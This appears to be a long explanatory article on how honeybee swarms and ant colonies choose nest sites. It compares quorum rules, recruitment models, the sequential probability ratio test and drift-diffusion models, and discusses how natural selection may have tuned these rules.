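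This gives colonies a reason to use quorums even when they are not short of time. *Quorum responses and consensus decision making*, a 2009 review, emphasised that a quorum lets a group trade speed for accuracy, whereas Marshall and colleagues analysed a single vote with no time pressure. They expect quorums below half when good options are rare or accepting a bad one is especially harmful. A honeybee swarm's quorum of roughly 150 visitors is less than half of a scout force of 400, which fits the prediction if accepting a bad home is a worse mistake than rejecting a good one. But the prediction also depends on how often single scouts accept good and bad cavities, so the quorum's size alone is weak support for it.

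The theory also fits insects imperfectly, because its quorum is a share of a fixed panel, while a colony's quorum is a number of insects at a site. Five acceptances out of ten inspections are good evidence for a site, but if 50 scouts inspect a bad site and each accepts it with probability 0.2, at least five will accept it 98% of the time. A colony with a fixed quorum would therefore accept almost any site that enough scouts visited if their support never lapsed. Support has to lapse, as it does when honeybees' dances get shorter, so that the number at a site reflects how well recent visitors rated it and not just how long the colony has known about it.

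### Copying where to look, but not what to conclude

*An associative account of collective learning* points out that explanations based on the jury theorem treat a collective decision as a simple tally, whereas animal groups often reach agreement through interaction and feedback. Scouts in a honeybee swarm, for example, constantly influence one another. In *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*, List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2009) modelled how the swarm can still benefit from separate judgements. They concluded that it can because a scout copies others' choice of where to look but judges the site for herself.

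The model has 200 scouts and five sites, with qualities of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10. At each step, a scout who is not dancing finds site j and starts dancing for it with probability

(1 − λ)πⱼ + λfⱼ.

Here πⱼ is her chance of finding the site unaided, set at 5%, and fⱼ is the share of scouts already dancing for it. The weight λ measures how much dances influence where she goes. When λ is 0 she ignores the dances, and when it is 1 she finds only sites that others are advertising.

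How long a scout dances depends on her estimate of the site's quality, which is the true quality multiplied by a random error. List and colleagues compared accurate scouts, whose estimates mostly fell between 82% and 122% of the true value, with inaccurate ones, whose estimates mostly fell between 37% and 272%. They ran each combination 250 times for 300 steps. The best site "led" if it had the most dancers at the end. It "won clearly" if it also had more than twice as many dancers as any rival and over a fifth of the scouts were dancing.

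| Influence of dances (λ) | Scouts' judgement | Best site led | Best site won clearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Accurate | 100% | 98% |
| 0.8 | Inaccurate | 95% | 80% |
| 0.5 | Accurate | 90% | 42% |
| 0.5 | Inaccurate | 88% | 38% |
| 0.2 | Accurate | 70% | 4% |
| 0.2 | Inaccurate | 76% | 3% |

Communication affected the outcome much more than the scouts' accuracy did. With too little communication, the swarm failed to agree rather than choosing a bad site. Across 1,500 runs, the second-best site won clearly only seven times, and no worse site ever did.

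The comparison between accurate and inaccurate scouts is not quite fair, though, because the inaccurate scouts danced about 60% longer on average. Their errors multiply the true quality, so large overestimates add more dancing than equally large underestimates remove. The extra dancing could have made up for some of the harm done by the errors.

Scouts who ignore dances can't agree on a site, because the number dancing for each site depends only on how long each dance lasts. By a rough calculation, the sites of quality 10 and 9 would have about 37 and 33 dancers. The better site would be ahead on average, but nothing would enlarge its lead. At the other extreme, if λ is 1 and nobody is dancing at the start, no scout ever finds a site.

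List and colleagues instead removed the scouts' independence. With probability μ, a scout joined a dance for a site without assessing it, and the length of her own dance did not depend on the site's quality. When μ was 1 and λ was 0.8, the swarm could still build up strong support for a site, but chance determined which one. In the run they illustrate, the swarm favoured the second worst of the five sites. The best site won reliably only when enough scouts assessed sites for themselves.

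A colony's decision can be compared with choosing a restaurant by how full it is. If the people inside chose it the same way, everyone may end up in the worst restaurant on the street. If nobody paid attention to others, an excellent restaurant in a back street might stay empty because too few people came across it.

List and colleagues acknowledge that these results are about the model. Real scouts do inspect a site before dancing for it, which matches a low μ. But the values of λ and the sites' qualities were not measured, and the model has no quorum at the site.

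### Why the best site pulls ahead

Galla (2009), in *Independence and interdependence in the nest-site choice by honeybee swarms*, simplified the model enough to solve it with equations. In his version, a scout doesn't fix the length of her dance when she starts. She stops at each step with a probability rⱼ, which is lower for better sites. Let u be the share of scouts who are not dancing. In a very large swarm, support for a site holds steady when it gains as many dancers as it loses:

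u[(1 − λ)πⱼ + λfⱼ] = rⱼfⱼ.

Solving for the site's share gives

fⱼ = (1 − λ)πⱼ/(rⱼ/u − λ).

When λ is large, rⱼ/u for the best site is only slightly larger than λ, so the denominator is close to zero and a small difference in rⱼ makes a large difference to the site's share. With Galla's settings, dances for the best site last only 11% longer on average than those for the second best. The equations give the two sites 28% and 25% of the scouts if λ is 0, about 58% and 24% if it is 0.5, and about 84% and 10% if it is 0.8.

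Galla solved the equations for about 160,000 combinations of λ and μ. The best site had a large lead only where scouts both paid attention to dances and judged sites for themselves, as in the original simulations. Some blind copying does little harm. With λ at 0.8 and μ at 0.5, the two best sites get shares of about 73% and 17%. If μ is 1, every site has the same stopping rate, so all sites get equal shares in the equations, and only chance can put one ahead in a real swarm.

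### Do larger swarms choose better?

Larger swarms should be less affected by chance. In Galla's model, the random variation in each site's share is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of scouts, so it is 2.5 times smaller with 2,500 scouts than with 400. In his simulations, the wrong site led less often in the larger swarm. But Galla let the dancing settle before he counted, whereas a real swarm commits as soon as a site reaches its quorum.

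In *Do small swarms have an advantage when house hunting?*, Schaerf, Makinson and colleagues (2013) combined a model of individual bees with field experiments. They assumed that larger swarms have more scouts. When simulated swarms chose between two sites and discovered one later than the other, larger swarms were less likely to choose the better site. When there were many sites that scouts could discover at any time, larger swarms were more accurate because they found good sites sooner.

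Extra scouts can be a disadvantage, as an invented example shows. Scouts find a good site three hours after a poor one. Support grows by half every hour at the good site and by a quarter at the poor one, and the quorum is 15. If two scouts start at each site, the good site reaches the quorum at about hour 8 and the poor one at about hour 9. If a larger swarm starts with eight scouts at each, the poor site reaches the quorum at about 2 hours and 50 minutes, before any scout has found the good one.

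The disadvantage would disappear if the larger swarm found the good site proportionately sooner, or if its quorum were four times as large. In the field, Schaerf and colleagues found that larger swarms committed more scouts to the search. This supports the assumption behind their model, but it doesn't show whether larger swarms choose better homes.

### Decoys and too many options

Comparing colonies with single ants of the same species shows more directly what pooling adds. One comparison uses decoys, inferior options that change how a chooser ranks two better ones. Suppose nests A and B are about equally attractive, and an experimenter adds a decoy that resembles B but has a brighter interior, which the ants dislike. A single ant that compares the nests may now favour B, because B is clearly better than the decoy, while A is harder to compare with the decoy.

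Stephen Pratt's group gave this test to 26 *Temnothorax* colonies, according to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*. The colonies split about equally between the two good nests, and decoys had no detectable effect. But a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. If a decoy had raised B's share from 50% to 70% and each colony had chosen once, a standard two-sided test would have missed the change more than half the time.

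Takao Sasaki and Pratt compared colonies with lone ants in 2011. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* summarises their finding that decoys swayed the lone ants but not the colonies. The colonies were made up of the same kind of ant, so the way they combined their members' judgements must have protected them from the decoys.

A colony can avoid the decoy effect because most of its ants never compare the nests. Suppose searching ants find all the nests equally often and accept A and B on 60% of visits each, but the decoy on only 10%. The decoy attracts a few ants, but the rest still divide equally between A and B, because an ant's chance of accepting either nest doesn't depend on the other options. Similarly, in the simulations in *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units*, adding a third, inferior option changed some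 units' choices but not the group's preference between the other two.

Lone ants also make worse decisions when they have more options, a problem called cognitive overload. *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2012) found that colonies cope better because their workers share the job of assessing the nests.

### Hard choices and easy ones

Colonies do not always do better than single ants. Sasaki, Granovskiy and Mann (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, had colonies and isolated *Temnothorax* ants choose between two nests. One nest was always dark, and the experimenters varied the brightness of the other. When the nests were nearly alike, colonies were more likely than lone ants to choose the darker one. When the difference was large, lone ants did better. On the easiest choices, lone ants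 were right about 90% of the time and colonies about 80%, according to Ed Yong's 2013 report *Madness of Crowds*.

Sasaki and colleagues attributed both results to positive feedback. When ants have found both nests, slightly more of them accept the darker one. Recruitment enlarges that small majority, so the colony can act on a difference that a single ant would often misjudge. But recruitment enlarges any lead, including one that arose because scouts happened to find the brighter nest first. If that nest reaches its quorum before ants have built up support for the darker one, the colony commits to it, much as a colony can get stuck on a long trail, and the ants in the brighter nest may not know that a darker one exists.

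A simple calculation reproduces the pattern. Suppose that in 40% of moves, a colony commits to the first nest it finds before the other has any support. If it is equally likely to find either nest first, it is right in half of those moves. Suppose a majority vote of 25 independent ants, standing in for the effect of recruitment, decides the other 60%. If each ant is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 85% of the time, and the colony is right in 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.85, or 71%, of its moves. If each ant is right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, but the colony still can't do better than 80%.

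The 40% figure was chosen to match the observed limit, so the calculation illustrates the explanation but doesn't test it. A better test is to let the ants find both nests before they have to move, which should remove the limit if the explanation is right. Stroeymeyt and colleagues found that rock ant colonies allowed to explore beforehand did choose better, but those ants also had more time to assess each nest.

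*Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* warns against drawing strong conclusions from the choices of isolated workers, because an ant rarely chooses a nest alone and natural selection has not shaped her to do so. Her ability to compare nests directly may still help her colony reunite after it has split between two nests. A colony that has settled in the brighter nest can also move again if its scouts later find the darker one, so an early mistake may lead to a second move rather than a permanently worse home.

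## Comparing colonies with the best possible sequential test

A majority vote of fixed size collects the same number of judgements even when the first few have already made the answer clear. A group that can stop early should need fewer. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which George Barnard and Abraham Wald developed independently during the Second World War, reaches the known lower limit on the number of judgements needed. It is therefore the standard for judging whether a colony decides as fast as possible for its error rate.

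### Stopping at a lead

The test compares two hypotheses, for example that site A is better and that site B is better. After each observation, it divides the probability of that observation if A is better by its probability if B is better. The logarithm of this ratio is positive when the observation favours A and negative when it favours B. The test adds up these logarithms, and it stops and chooses A if the total reaches an upper threshold, or B if it reaches a lower one.

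Suppose each observation is one scout's independent judgement, and 60% of judgements favour the better site. A judgement for A is then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely when A is better as when B is better. Each judgement for A adds log 1.5 to the total, and each judgement for B subtracts the same amount. The total therefore depends only on the difference between the number of judgements for each site, so the test stops when one site leads by a fixed number of judgements.

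With a lead of 8, the odds in favour of the leading site are 1.5⁸, or about 25.6 to 1. If the two sites were equally likely to be better at the start, the probability of error is

1/(1 + 1.5⁸) ≈ 3.8%.

The better site's lead grows by an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per judgement. It ends at +8 about 96.2% of the time and at −8 about 3.8% of the time, so the average final lead is 7.4. The test therefore needs 7.4/0.2 = 37 judgements on average.

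A majority vote needs about 77 judgements to get its error down to 3.8%. It can stop once 39 favour one site, because the rest can't change the result, but it still needs about 65 on average. Stopping this way turns the vote into a race to collect 39 judgements. A race can stop at 39 to 38, when the odds in favour of the leading site are only 1.5 to 1, yet continue at 30 to 5, when they are more than 25,000 to 1. The SPRT saves time by stopping when the evidence is strong, regardless of how many judgements that took.

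Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006, *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*). Raising the threshold makes decisions more accurate but slower. Requiring a lead of 4 gives an error rate of 16.5% after about 13 judgements, while requiring a lead of 16 gives 0.15% after about 80.

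### The same test in continuous time

When evidence arrives continuously, the SPRT becomes the drift-diffusion model. A quantity x, the net evidence for the better option, starts at zero and changes according to

dx = m dt + c dW.

Here m is the average rate at which evidence builds up, c is the strength of the noise, and dW is a random fluctuation. The decision comes when x reaches z, the correct threshold, or −z, the wrong one. The model gives

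error rate = 1/(1 + e^(2mz/c²))

mean decision time = (z/m) tanh(mz/c²),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. In the scout example, the lead grows by 0.2 per judgement with a variance of 0.96. Putting m = 0.2, c² = 0.96 and z = 8 into the formulas gives an error of 3.4% after 37.2 judgements, close to the exact 3.8% and 37.

Neuroscientists use this model to explain how monkeys judge which way a field of dots is moving. Some dots move together and the rest at random. Neurons in one area of the monkey's brain respond to the movement, but their firing is too noisy at any one moment for a reliable decision. Neurons in a second area seem to add up this evidence over time, with separate populations for left and right. The time at which their firing reaches a fixed rate predicts when the monkey will move its eyes to answer.

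In a house-hunting colony, the groups of scouts committed to each site correspond to these populations, and the quorum corresponds to the threshold. But in the SPRT the decision depends on one option's lead over the other, while a quorum depends on the number of insects at one site. The same problem arises for neurons, and Bogacz and colleagues show how inhibition can solve it.

### How two totals can track one lead

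In one of the models they analyse, two populations with activities y₁ and y₂ add up evidence arriving at rates I₁ and I₂:

dy₁ = (I₁ − ky₁ − wy₂)dt + c dW₁

dy₂ = (I₂ − ky₂ − wy₁)dt + c dW₂.

The leak k makes each population's activity fade, and the inhibition w makes each population suppress the other. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change in the lead:

d(y₁ − y₂) = [I₁ − I₂ + (w − k)(y₁ − y₂)]dt + noise.

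If inhibition and leak are equal, the term containing w − k disappears and the lead follows the drift-diffusion model. If the leak is stronger, old evidence fades and recent evidence counts for more. If inhibition is stronger, a lead grows faster as it gets larger, so early evidence counts for too much.

Adding the equations shows how a threshold on one population can become a threshold on the lead:

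d(y₁ + y₂) = [I₁ + I₂ − (k + w)(y₁ + y₂)]dt + noise.

When k + w is large, the total activity quickly settles near (I₁ + I₂)/(k + w), so one population can reach its threshold only by getting a fixed distance ahead of the other. When k and w are both zero, the total keeps growing and the model is a race, like the vote that stops at 39. Of the six models that Bogacz and colleagues compared, the race was the only one they could not reduce to the drift-diffusion model.

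### Scouts that convert their rivals

Marshall and colleagues applied the same analysis to house-hunting colonies in 2009, and the result favoured models in which supporters of one site directly convert supporters of the other.

A simplified swarm shows why direct conversion works. Suppose 100 scouts are split evenly between two sites, and every scout supports one of them. When two rivals meet, one may convert the other. The number of scouts supporting the better site then describes the whole swarm. Each conversion raises that number by one with probability 0.6 or lowers it by one with probability 0.4, whatever the current split, because any meeting between rivals could go either way. If the quorum is 58, a site needs a net gain of 8 supporters to win. The swarm therefore chooses the worse site 3.8% of the time and takes an average of 37 conversions to decide, exactly as in the SPRT.

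The pace of conversions barely affects how closely the swarm matches the best possible test. Scouts for rival sites meet slightly less often as one site gains a lead, but at a 58 to 42 split they still meet 97% as often as at 50 to 50. A more important limit is that the swarm makes the best use only of the evidence expressed in conversions. If scouts know more about the sites than they express through conversions, a different procedure could be faster.

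A colony no longer matches the best possible sequential test when many scouts are uncommitted. The total number of supporters can then vary, so a site might reach a quorum of 40 when its rival has 10 supporters or 38. A scout who becomes uncommitted again also reduces one site's support without adding to the other's, so the lead no longer changes in steps of constant size and probability.

The 2009 analysis predicted how colonies should be organised, and the same researchers set out to test those predictions in a three-year, £500,000 project. It began that August, with experiments on rock ants in Bristol and honeybees in the United States, according to the University of Sheffield's *Optimal Collective Decision-Making in Social Insect Colonies*. The bees turned out to be organised differently from the favoured model. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues' 2012 study, *Stop Signals Provide Cross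 Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, which Marshall co-wrote, presents a model in which a stopped dancer becomes uncommitted instead of joining the signaller's site.

Swarms with stop signals can still come close to the optimal test, but only when the strength of signalling suits the quality of the sites. In the model that Pais and colleagues analysed, the growth rate of a lead between two equal sites plays the same role as w − k for neurons, so the swarm is balanced only where that rate is zero. This happens at the critical signalling strength for breaking a tie, which is higher for poor sites than for good ones, so a swarm with a fixed strength can't be balanced for both. At a strength of 2, for example, a small lead shrinks by about 12% per unit of time when the sites are worth 2, and grows by about 4% when they are worth 3.

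Direct conversion has a similar weakness, because abandonment acts as a leak and can deadlock the swarm over two equal sites. Real scouts do abandon sites, so the 2009 result shows what a colony of simple insects could achieve but is a poor description of how honeybees decide.

### How much exact balance matters

Holmes and Cohen, in *Optimality and Some of Its Discontents*, also find that leaky competing populations reduce to drift-diffusion only in special cases. A colony is unlikely to match one of these cases exactly, so it matters how much performance it loses when it doesn't.

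Bogacz and colleagues give the error rate of an unbalanced system that has to choose at a fixed time T. With λ = w − k, it is as accurate as a balanced system that has observed for only

(2/λ) tanh(λT/2).

If λT is 1, any existing lead would grow 2.7-fold during the decision even without new evidence, but the system is still as accurate as a balanced one given only 92% of the time. The figure is also 92% if λT is −1, which would shrink an existing lead to 37% of its size. These moderate imbalances therefore waste little evidence. If λT is 4 or −4, leads would grow 55-fold or almost vanish, and the figure falls to 48%, so the system wastes about half the evidence.

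The formula applies to decisions at a set time, and a colony that waits for a quorum could lose more or less than it predicts. The formula still answers part of the objection, because a colony may be near-optimal over quite a wide range of settings, although only one exact setting is optimal. Even the race to 39, with no inhibition, needs only about 1.8 times as many judgements as the SPRT to reach the same accuracy.

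### Many sites, found at different times

The SPRT assumes that evidence about both options arrives from the start. But scouts may find a poor site first and build support for it before finding a good one. Suppose that in the simplified swarm, 54 scouts support the poor site and 46 support the good one when conversions between the two begin. With a quorum of 58, the swarm chooses wrongly 20% of the time instead of 3.8%. A statistician would not count the poor site's extra supporters as evidence of its quality, because they result from its earlier discovery.

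Honeybees gradually shorten their dances for a site, which acts as a leak in the swarm's evidence. When evidence is steady, this leak loses information and makes the swarm perform worse by the standard of the SPRT, the optimal test for two options. But swarms usually find sites at different times, and the leak can then help by letting the first site's head start fade, which protects the swarm from committing to the first site it finds.

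With three or more sites, the difference in support between two of them no longer summarises all the evidence, and the proof by Wald and Wolfowitz does not apply. Reina and colleagues find that swarms choosing among many sites do best with an intermediate frequency of signalling. They suggest that the density of suitable cavities influenced how often bees evolved to signal. If so, a swarm in a habitat with unusually many or few cavities might decide less efficiently than it could.

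Marshall and Reina note that constraints such as robustness may limit how closely an animal can approach a narrowly defined optimum. A rule that does fairly well with two, five or a dozen sites may serve a colony better than one that is perfect with two and fails with three. This is a good reason not to expect colonies to match the SPRT, and it means that a match would be weak evidence that a colony makes good choices of home outside a two-box experiment.

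### Accuracy or value

Even a colony that matched the SPRT would be optimising accuracy rather than the value of the nest it chooses. In *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs*, Pirrone, Stafford and Marshall (2014) argue that value is what matters in most natural decisions. Marshall also led the 2009 analysis, so he is partly criticising his own earlier standard.

The SPRT takes longest when two sites are equally good, even though the choice then matters least, because the group has to wait until chance gives one site the required lead. With a required lead of 8, this takes an average of 64 judgements, compared with 37 when 60% of judgements favour the better site. The test also takes just as long to choose between two excellent sites as between two barely habitable ones, because only the difference between the sites affects it.

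A group could correct for this by adjusting its threshold. The standard method is to minimise Bayes risk, a weighted sum of decision time and the losses from wrong choices. Suppose each judgement reduces a colony's future benefit by 0.1 units, and 60% of judgements favour the better site. If the worse site is worth 80 units less than the better one, the best threshold is a lead of 10 judgements, and the colony loses 6.2 units on average through time and errors. If the worse site is worth only 2 units less, the colony does best to act on the first judgement, which loses it 0.9 units on average. Waiting for a lead of 10 would then lose it about 4.9 units.

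But to set its threshold this way, the colony has to know how much is at stake before it compares the sites. People in an experiment can learn the stakes over many similar trials. Pirrone and colleagues argue that animals in nature seldom get that chance, and a swarm may choose a home only once.

A group that does not know how hard its choice is could also lower its threshold as time passes. If only 52% of judgements favour the better site, a group that waits for a lead of 8 takes 62 judgements on average and still chooses wrongly 35% of the time. A long stalemate is therefore a sign that the sites are similar, and settling for a smaller lead would save time with little loss. Pirrone and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have proposed extending the drift-diffusion model with changing thresholds and growing urgency, but they object that the trade-off in these models is still between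 time and accuracy.

Accuracy is the right criterion for some decisions. Pirrone and colleagues give the example of a foraging animal that has to decide whether a predator is nearby. It loses a meal if it flees unnecessarily, but may be killed if it stays too long. A honeybee colony faces a similar danger when choosing a nest, because it will die in a cavity too small to hold enough honey for winter. To avoid this, the colony has to distinguish adequate cavities from inadequate ones, whereas the two-site test only identifies the better of two, even if the colony would die in either.

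Whether a swarm should decide faster between better sites depends on how delay harms it. Suppose a swarm must choose between two sites and loses 2 units for every hour it waits. The same decision threshold then suits sites worth 100 and 90 and sites worth 20 and 10, because the difference in value and the hourly loss are the same. Now suppose instead that the swarm has a 2% chance per hour of dying before it moves. An hour's wait reduces the expected value by about 1.9 units when the sites are worth 100 and 90, but only about 0.3 when they are worth 20 and 10, so the swarm should decide faster between the better pair.

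Individual decision-makers are also predicted to choose faster when their options are better, and *Single-trial dynamics explain magnitude sensitive decision making* cites experimental evidence for such a speed–value trade-off. *Sensitivity of reaction time to the magnitude of rewards reveals the cost-structure* questions whether value-based choices meet the assumptions that make the drift-diffusion model optimal.

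The stop-signal model responds to value without a threshold being set for each choice. When one site is clearly better, it behaves more like the drift-diffusion model, and Pirrone and colleagues say that it can then manage the speed–accuracy trade-off but does not optimise it. This may still benefit a colony, which loses some speed when choosing between unequal sites but avoids pointless delay between equal ones. The overall benefit depends on how often swarms face each kind of choice, which we can't learn from the model.

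### What colony decision times could reveal

Rock ants choose faster and less accurately in harsh conditions. Lowering the threshold has this effect in both a race and the optimal test, so the change doesn't show that the ants use anything like the optimal test. A better clue is how much longer colonies take over hard choices than over easy ones. The table compares two rules that both have a 3.8% error rate when 60% of judgements favour the better site.

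| Judgements favouring the better site | Average number needed for a lead of 8 | Average number needed in a race to 39 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal sites) | 64 | 71 |
| 60% | 37 | 65 |
| 80% | 13 | 49 |

Under the lead rule, a choice between equal sites takes almost five times as long as the easiest choice in the table, compared with about one and a half times as long in the race.

Psychologists can test such predictions in detail because people make hundreds of quick decisions in a session. Bogacz and colleagues had 20 adults judge the direction of moving dots for one cent per correct answer, and varied the delay before the next trial. They fitted an extended drift-diffusion model to one representative participant's error rates and spread of response times for right and wrong answers. The fitted threshold rose from 0.16 with the shortest delay to 0.22 with the longest, and to 0.26 when errors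 brought an extra delay. The participant apparently became more careful when there was less to gain from answering quickly.

A comparable fit for colonies would take far more work. Measuring an error rate of about 20% to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 decisions at each level of difficulty, and a single move can last hours. Most choice experiments on colonies have used a few dozen trials or fewer.

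*Temnothorax rugatulus* colonies moved sooner when offered two nests than when offered one, which hints that their decisions work like a race between the options. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* tested these colonies against a race model taken from research on vertebrates.

This counts against the idea that these colonies use the optimal test, because a race without inhibition does not reduce to it. But the evidence is indirect. The experimenters compared two nests with one instead of varying how much two nests differed, and they timed the whole move, including the search and the carrying. A second nest may have helped simply because scouts found somewhere to live sooner. The ants also lack the honeybee's stop signal, so bee swarms might behave differently.

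A cleaner experiment would let colonies explore two nests in advance, as Stroeymeyt and colleagues did, and then vary the difference in quality between them. Searching would add little to the decision time, and the experimenters could record when carrying began. They would need fewer than 250 moves at each level, perhaps a few dozen, to tell a fivefold slowdown from a one-and-a-half-fold one.

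## In what sense natural selection did the optimizing

A colony can use a well-chosen quorum even though none of its members worked out how large it should be. The usual explanation is that natural selection set the size. Colonies whose workers followed slightly different rules survived and reproduced at different rates, and new colonies inherited some of those differences. Over many generations, the rules that served colonies best became common, and a colony choosing a nest today follows the rules it inherited.

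A setting can be a fixed number, such as how many circuits a bee's dance loses between trips, or a response to conditions, such as the lower quorum that Franks and colleagues found in rock ants under harsh conditions.

### What selection between colonies requires

Selection can tune a rule only if colonies differ in it, the differences affect how well colonies survive or reproduce, and new colonies inherit them. Animal breeders express this as

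R = h²S.

Here S is the difference between a trait's average among successful parents and its average in the whole population, h² is the heritable share of the variation, and R is the change in the average in the next generation. Suppose the average quorum is 15, but colonies that reproduce average 17. If h² is 0.3, the next generation's average is 15.6. If h² is zero, the average stays at 15 no matter how many colonies die from choosing badly.

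A setting that gives colonies a small advantage can spread, but slowly. If colonies with a new setting leave 2% more daughter colonies than others and pass the setting on perfectly, it takes about 700 generations to spread from one colony in 1,000 to 999 in 1,000. With a 20% advantage, it takes about 76 generations.

For selection to optimize a colony's decisions, it must also act mainly on colonies. Marshall and Reina point out that in groups of weakly related animals, such as flocks of starlings, selection on individuals is much stronger than selection on groups, so a flock's behaviour has to be explained by what each bird gains. In ants and honeybees, by contrast, most workers never reproduce, and a worker passes on her genes mainly by helping relatives in her colony reproduce.

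A rule that looks wrong for an individual ant can still be right for the colony. Marshall and Reina cite experiments on black garden ants in which individual foragers avoided risky food sources even when those sources were as good on average as safer ones. But together, the foragers made the colony indifferent to risk and maximised the food it brought in.

### Where a worker and her colony disagree

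Male ants and bees develop from unfertilised eggs, so workers can produce sons without mating. A worker shares half her genes with her own son and, by the usual measure of relatedness, only a quarter with her brother. All else being equal, she would pass on more of her genes if the colony raised her son instead of the queen's.

Her nestmates may have reason to stop her. If the queen mated with n males who fathered equal numbers of workers, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is

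1/8 + 1/(4n).

If a queen mates with one male, a worker's relatedness to her nestmates' sons is 0.375, so she is more closely related to them than to her brothers. If the queen mates with ten males, it is 0.15, and the worker is more closely related to her brothers. Honeybee queens typically mate with about a dozen males or more, and Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher showed in 1989 that honeybee workers remove most of the eggs that other workers lay.

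Workers and queens can also disagree about how many males and new queens to raise. In a colony whose queen mated once, a worker is three times as closely related to her sisters as to her brothers, while the queen is equally related to her sons and daughters.

Such disputes should have little effect on the choice of a nest. When a honeybee colony divides, a daughter queen stays behind with the remaining workers, according to American Scientist. A worker might have an interest in which queen she joins. But once she is in the swarm, she can't found a colony alone, and any relatives she helps raise there will need the same cavity, so a scout who danced for a bad site would endanger her own relatives.

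### Swarms with different settings

In 2006, Kevin Passino and Thomas Seeley tested the idea of tuning by simulating a honeybee swarm and varying the quorum and the rate at which dances get shorter. They measured how long the swarm took to decide and how often it chose the best site, and concluded that evolution seems to have produced values that balance speed against accuracy. They also varied how readily scouts searched for themselves instead of following dances, and again found that the bees' behaviour seemed suited to choosing fairly quickly with a low risk of a poor choice.

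The worked example of dancing scouts shows why an intermediate rate of decay can be useful. In its first dance, a scout makes 90 circuits for an excellent site or 30 for a mediocre one, and every 45 circuits recruit one new dancer.

| Circuits lost between dances | Recruits per scout, excellent site | Recruits per scout, mediocre site |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 7 | 1 |
| 45 | 3 | 0.7 |

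If each dance is only 5 circuits shorter than the last, a mediocre site that scouts find early can build a large lead. If each is 45 circuits shorter, support for an excellent site grows more slowly, and a swarm that has found only mediocre sites may never choose one, because its dancers don't recruit enough scouts to replace themselves. Real dances shorten by about 15 circuits each time, which matches the middle row, but this isn't evidence of tuning because the example's recruitment rate is invented.

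Passino and Seeley's result is better evidence, because they compared the bees' parameter values with alternatives in a model of the whole process. But they found that the bees' values balance speed and accuracy, and almost any intermediate quorum does that to some extent. The simulation could not measure how many colonies die because of an hour's delay or a worse cavity. A researcher would need those death rates to show that selection favoured a quorum of about 15 bees at the site over one of 10 or 25.

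Comparing species offers another test. Stephen Pratt's *Behavioral mechanisms of collective nest-site choice by the ant Temnothorax curvispinosus* found that acorn ants follow much the same rules as rock ants, but with significantly different settings. A model he fitted to the acorn ants suggested that rock ants put more emphasis on speed. We would expect this if selection had adjusted an inherited set of rules to different ways of life. But with only two species, one could match almost any difference in behavior to some difference in habitat afterwards.

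Honeybees and rock ants both recruit according to a site's quality and use a quorum, although their lineages separated more than 100 million years ago. This suggests that selection favoured these mechanisms twice, but insects with little information may also have few other ways to agree on a site. The two species also differ, since the ants have no stop signal and the bees never carry one another to a new home. UKRI's *Optimal Collective Decision-Making in Social Insects*, a research grant summary, therefore overstates the similarity when it describes them as having converged on almost identical mechanisms.

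### Why rock ants don't switch more readily

A rock ant that has committed to a poor nest could help her colony by switching when she finds a better one. But *Noise, cost and speed-accuracy trade-offs*, a 2006 modelling paper by James Marshall and colleagues, argues that colonies whose ants switch more readily no longer choose more accurately once the model includes the errors ants make in judging nests and the time they spend on it.

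A simplified colony shows the effect of errors. Suppose ants keep visiting both nests and switch whenever the other seems better, but misjudge which is better with probability e. If a share x of them supports the good nest, the numbers settle when as many ants leave it as join it:

xe = (1 − x)(1 − e), so x = 1 − e.

If ants are wrong 30% of the time, switching pushes support for the good nest towards 70%, which would reduce accuracy in a colony where recruitment has already brought 80% of the ants to that nest. If ants are wrong only 10% of the time, switching would help, but each extra visit takes time the ant could have spent carrying nestmates.

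The paper concludes that the ants' decision-making is probably Pareto-optimal "in one crucial regard". A system is Pareto-optimal if no available change would improve it on one criterion without worsening it on another. Here, making ants more willing to change their minds could not improve overall accuracy without slowing the colony down.

Saying that the colony's rule is Pareto-optimal is a much weaker claim than saying it is the best possible rule, because many very different rules can be Pareto-optimal at once. Suppose again that 60% of arriving ants go to the good nest and the colony moves to the first nest that reaches its quorum. A good nest is worth 100 units and a poor one 50, and the colony loses either 1 unit or 0.1 units with each arrival it waits for.

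| Quorum | Chooses the good nest | Average arrivals | Net benefit at 1 unit per arrival | Net benefit at 0.1 units per arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 | 79.0 | 79.9 |
| 4 | 71% | 5.7 | 79.8 | 84.9 |
| 10 | 81% | 15.8 | 74.9 | 89.1 |

None of these quorums is both faster and more accurate than another, so all three are Pareto-optimal within this set. A colony that moves into the first nest any ant accepts meets this standard, as does one that waits for ten ants. Pareto optimality doesn't determine which colony benefits most, because that depends on how harmful delay is.

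The table also shows why selection may leave a setting imprecise. When delay is very harmful, a quorum of 4 gains the colony only about 1% more than a quorum of 1. In a small population, chance deaths can easily outweigh this advantage.

A Pareto comparison can still rule a design out. *Stop-Signaling Reduces Split Decisions without Impairing Accuracy in the Honeybee Nest-Site Selection* (2016) describes a model in which, according to the title, stop signals make split decisions less common without harming accuracy. If they don't slow the swarm either, a swarm without them is not Pareto-optimal. But the result depends on which criteria and which changes to the design a researcher includes. In some of the settings that Masuda and colleagues tried, sending out more scouts made a colony both faster and more accurate, so a colony with few scouts was not Pareto-optimal by those two criteria. If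 searching is dangerous, adding the number of ants lost as a third criterion could make the same colony Pareto-optimal.

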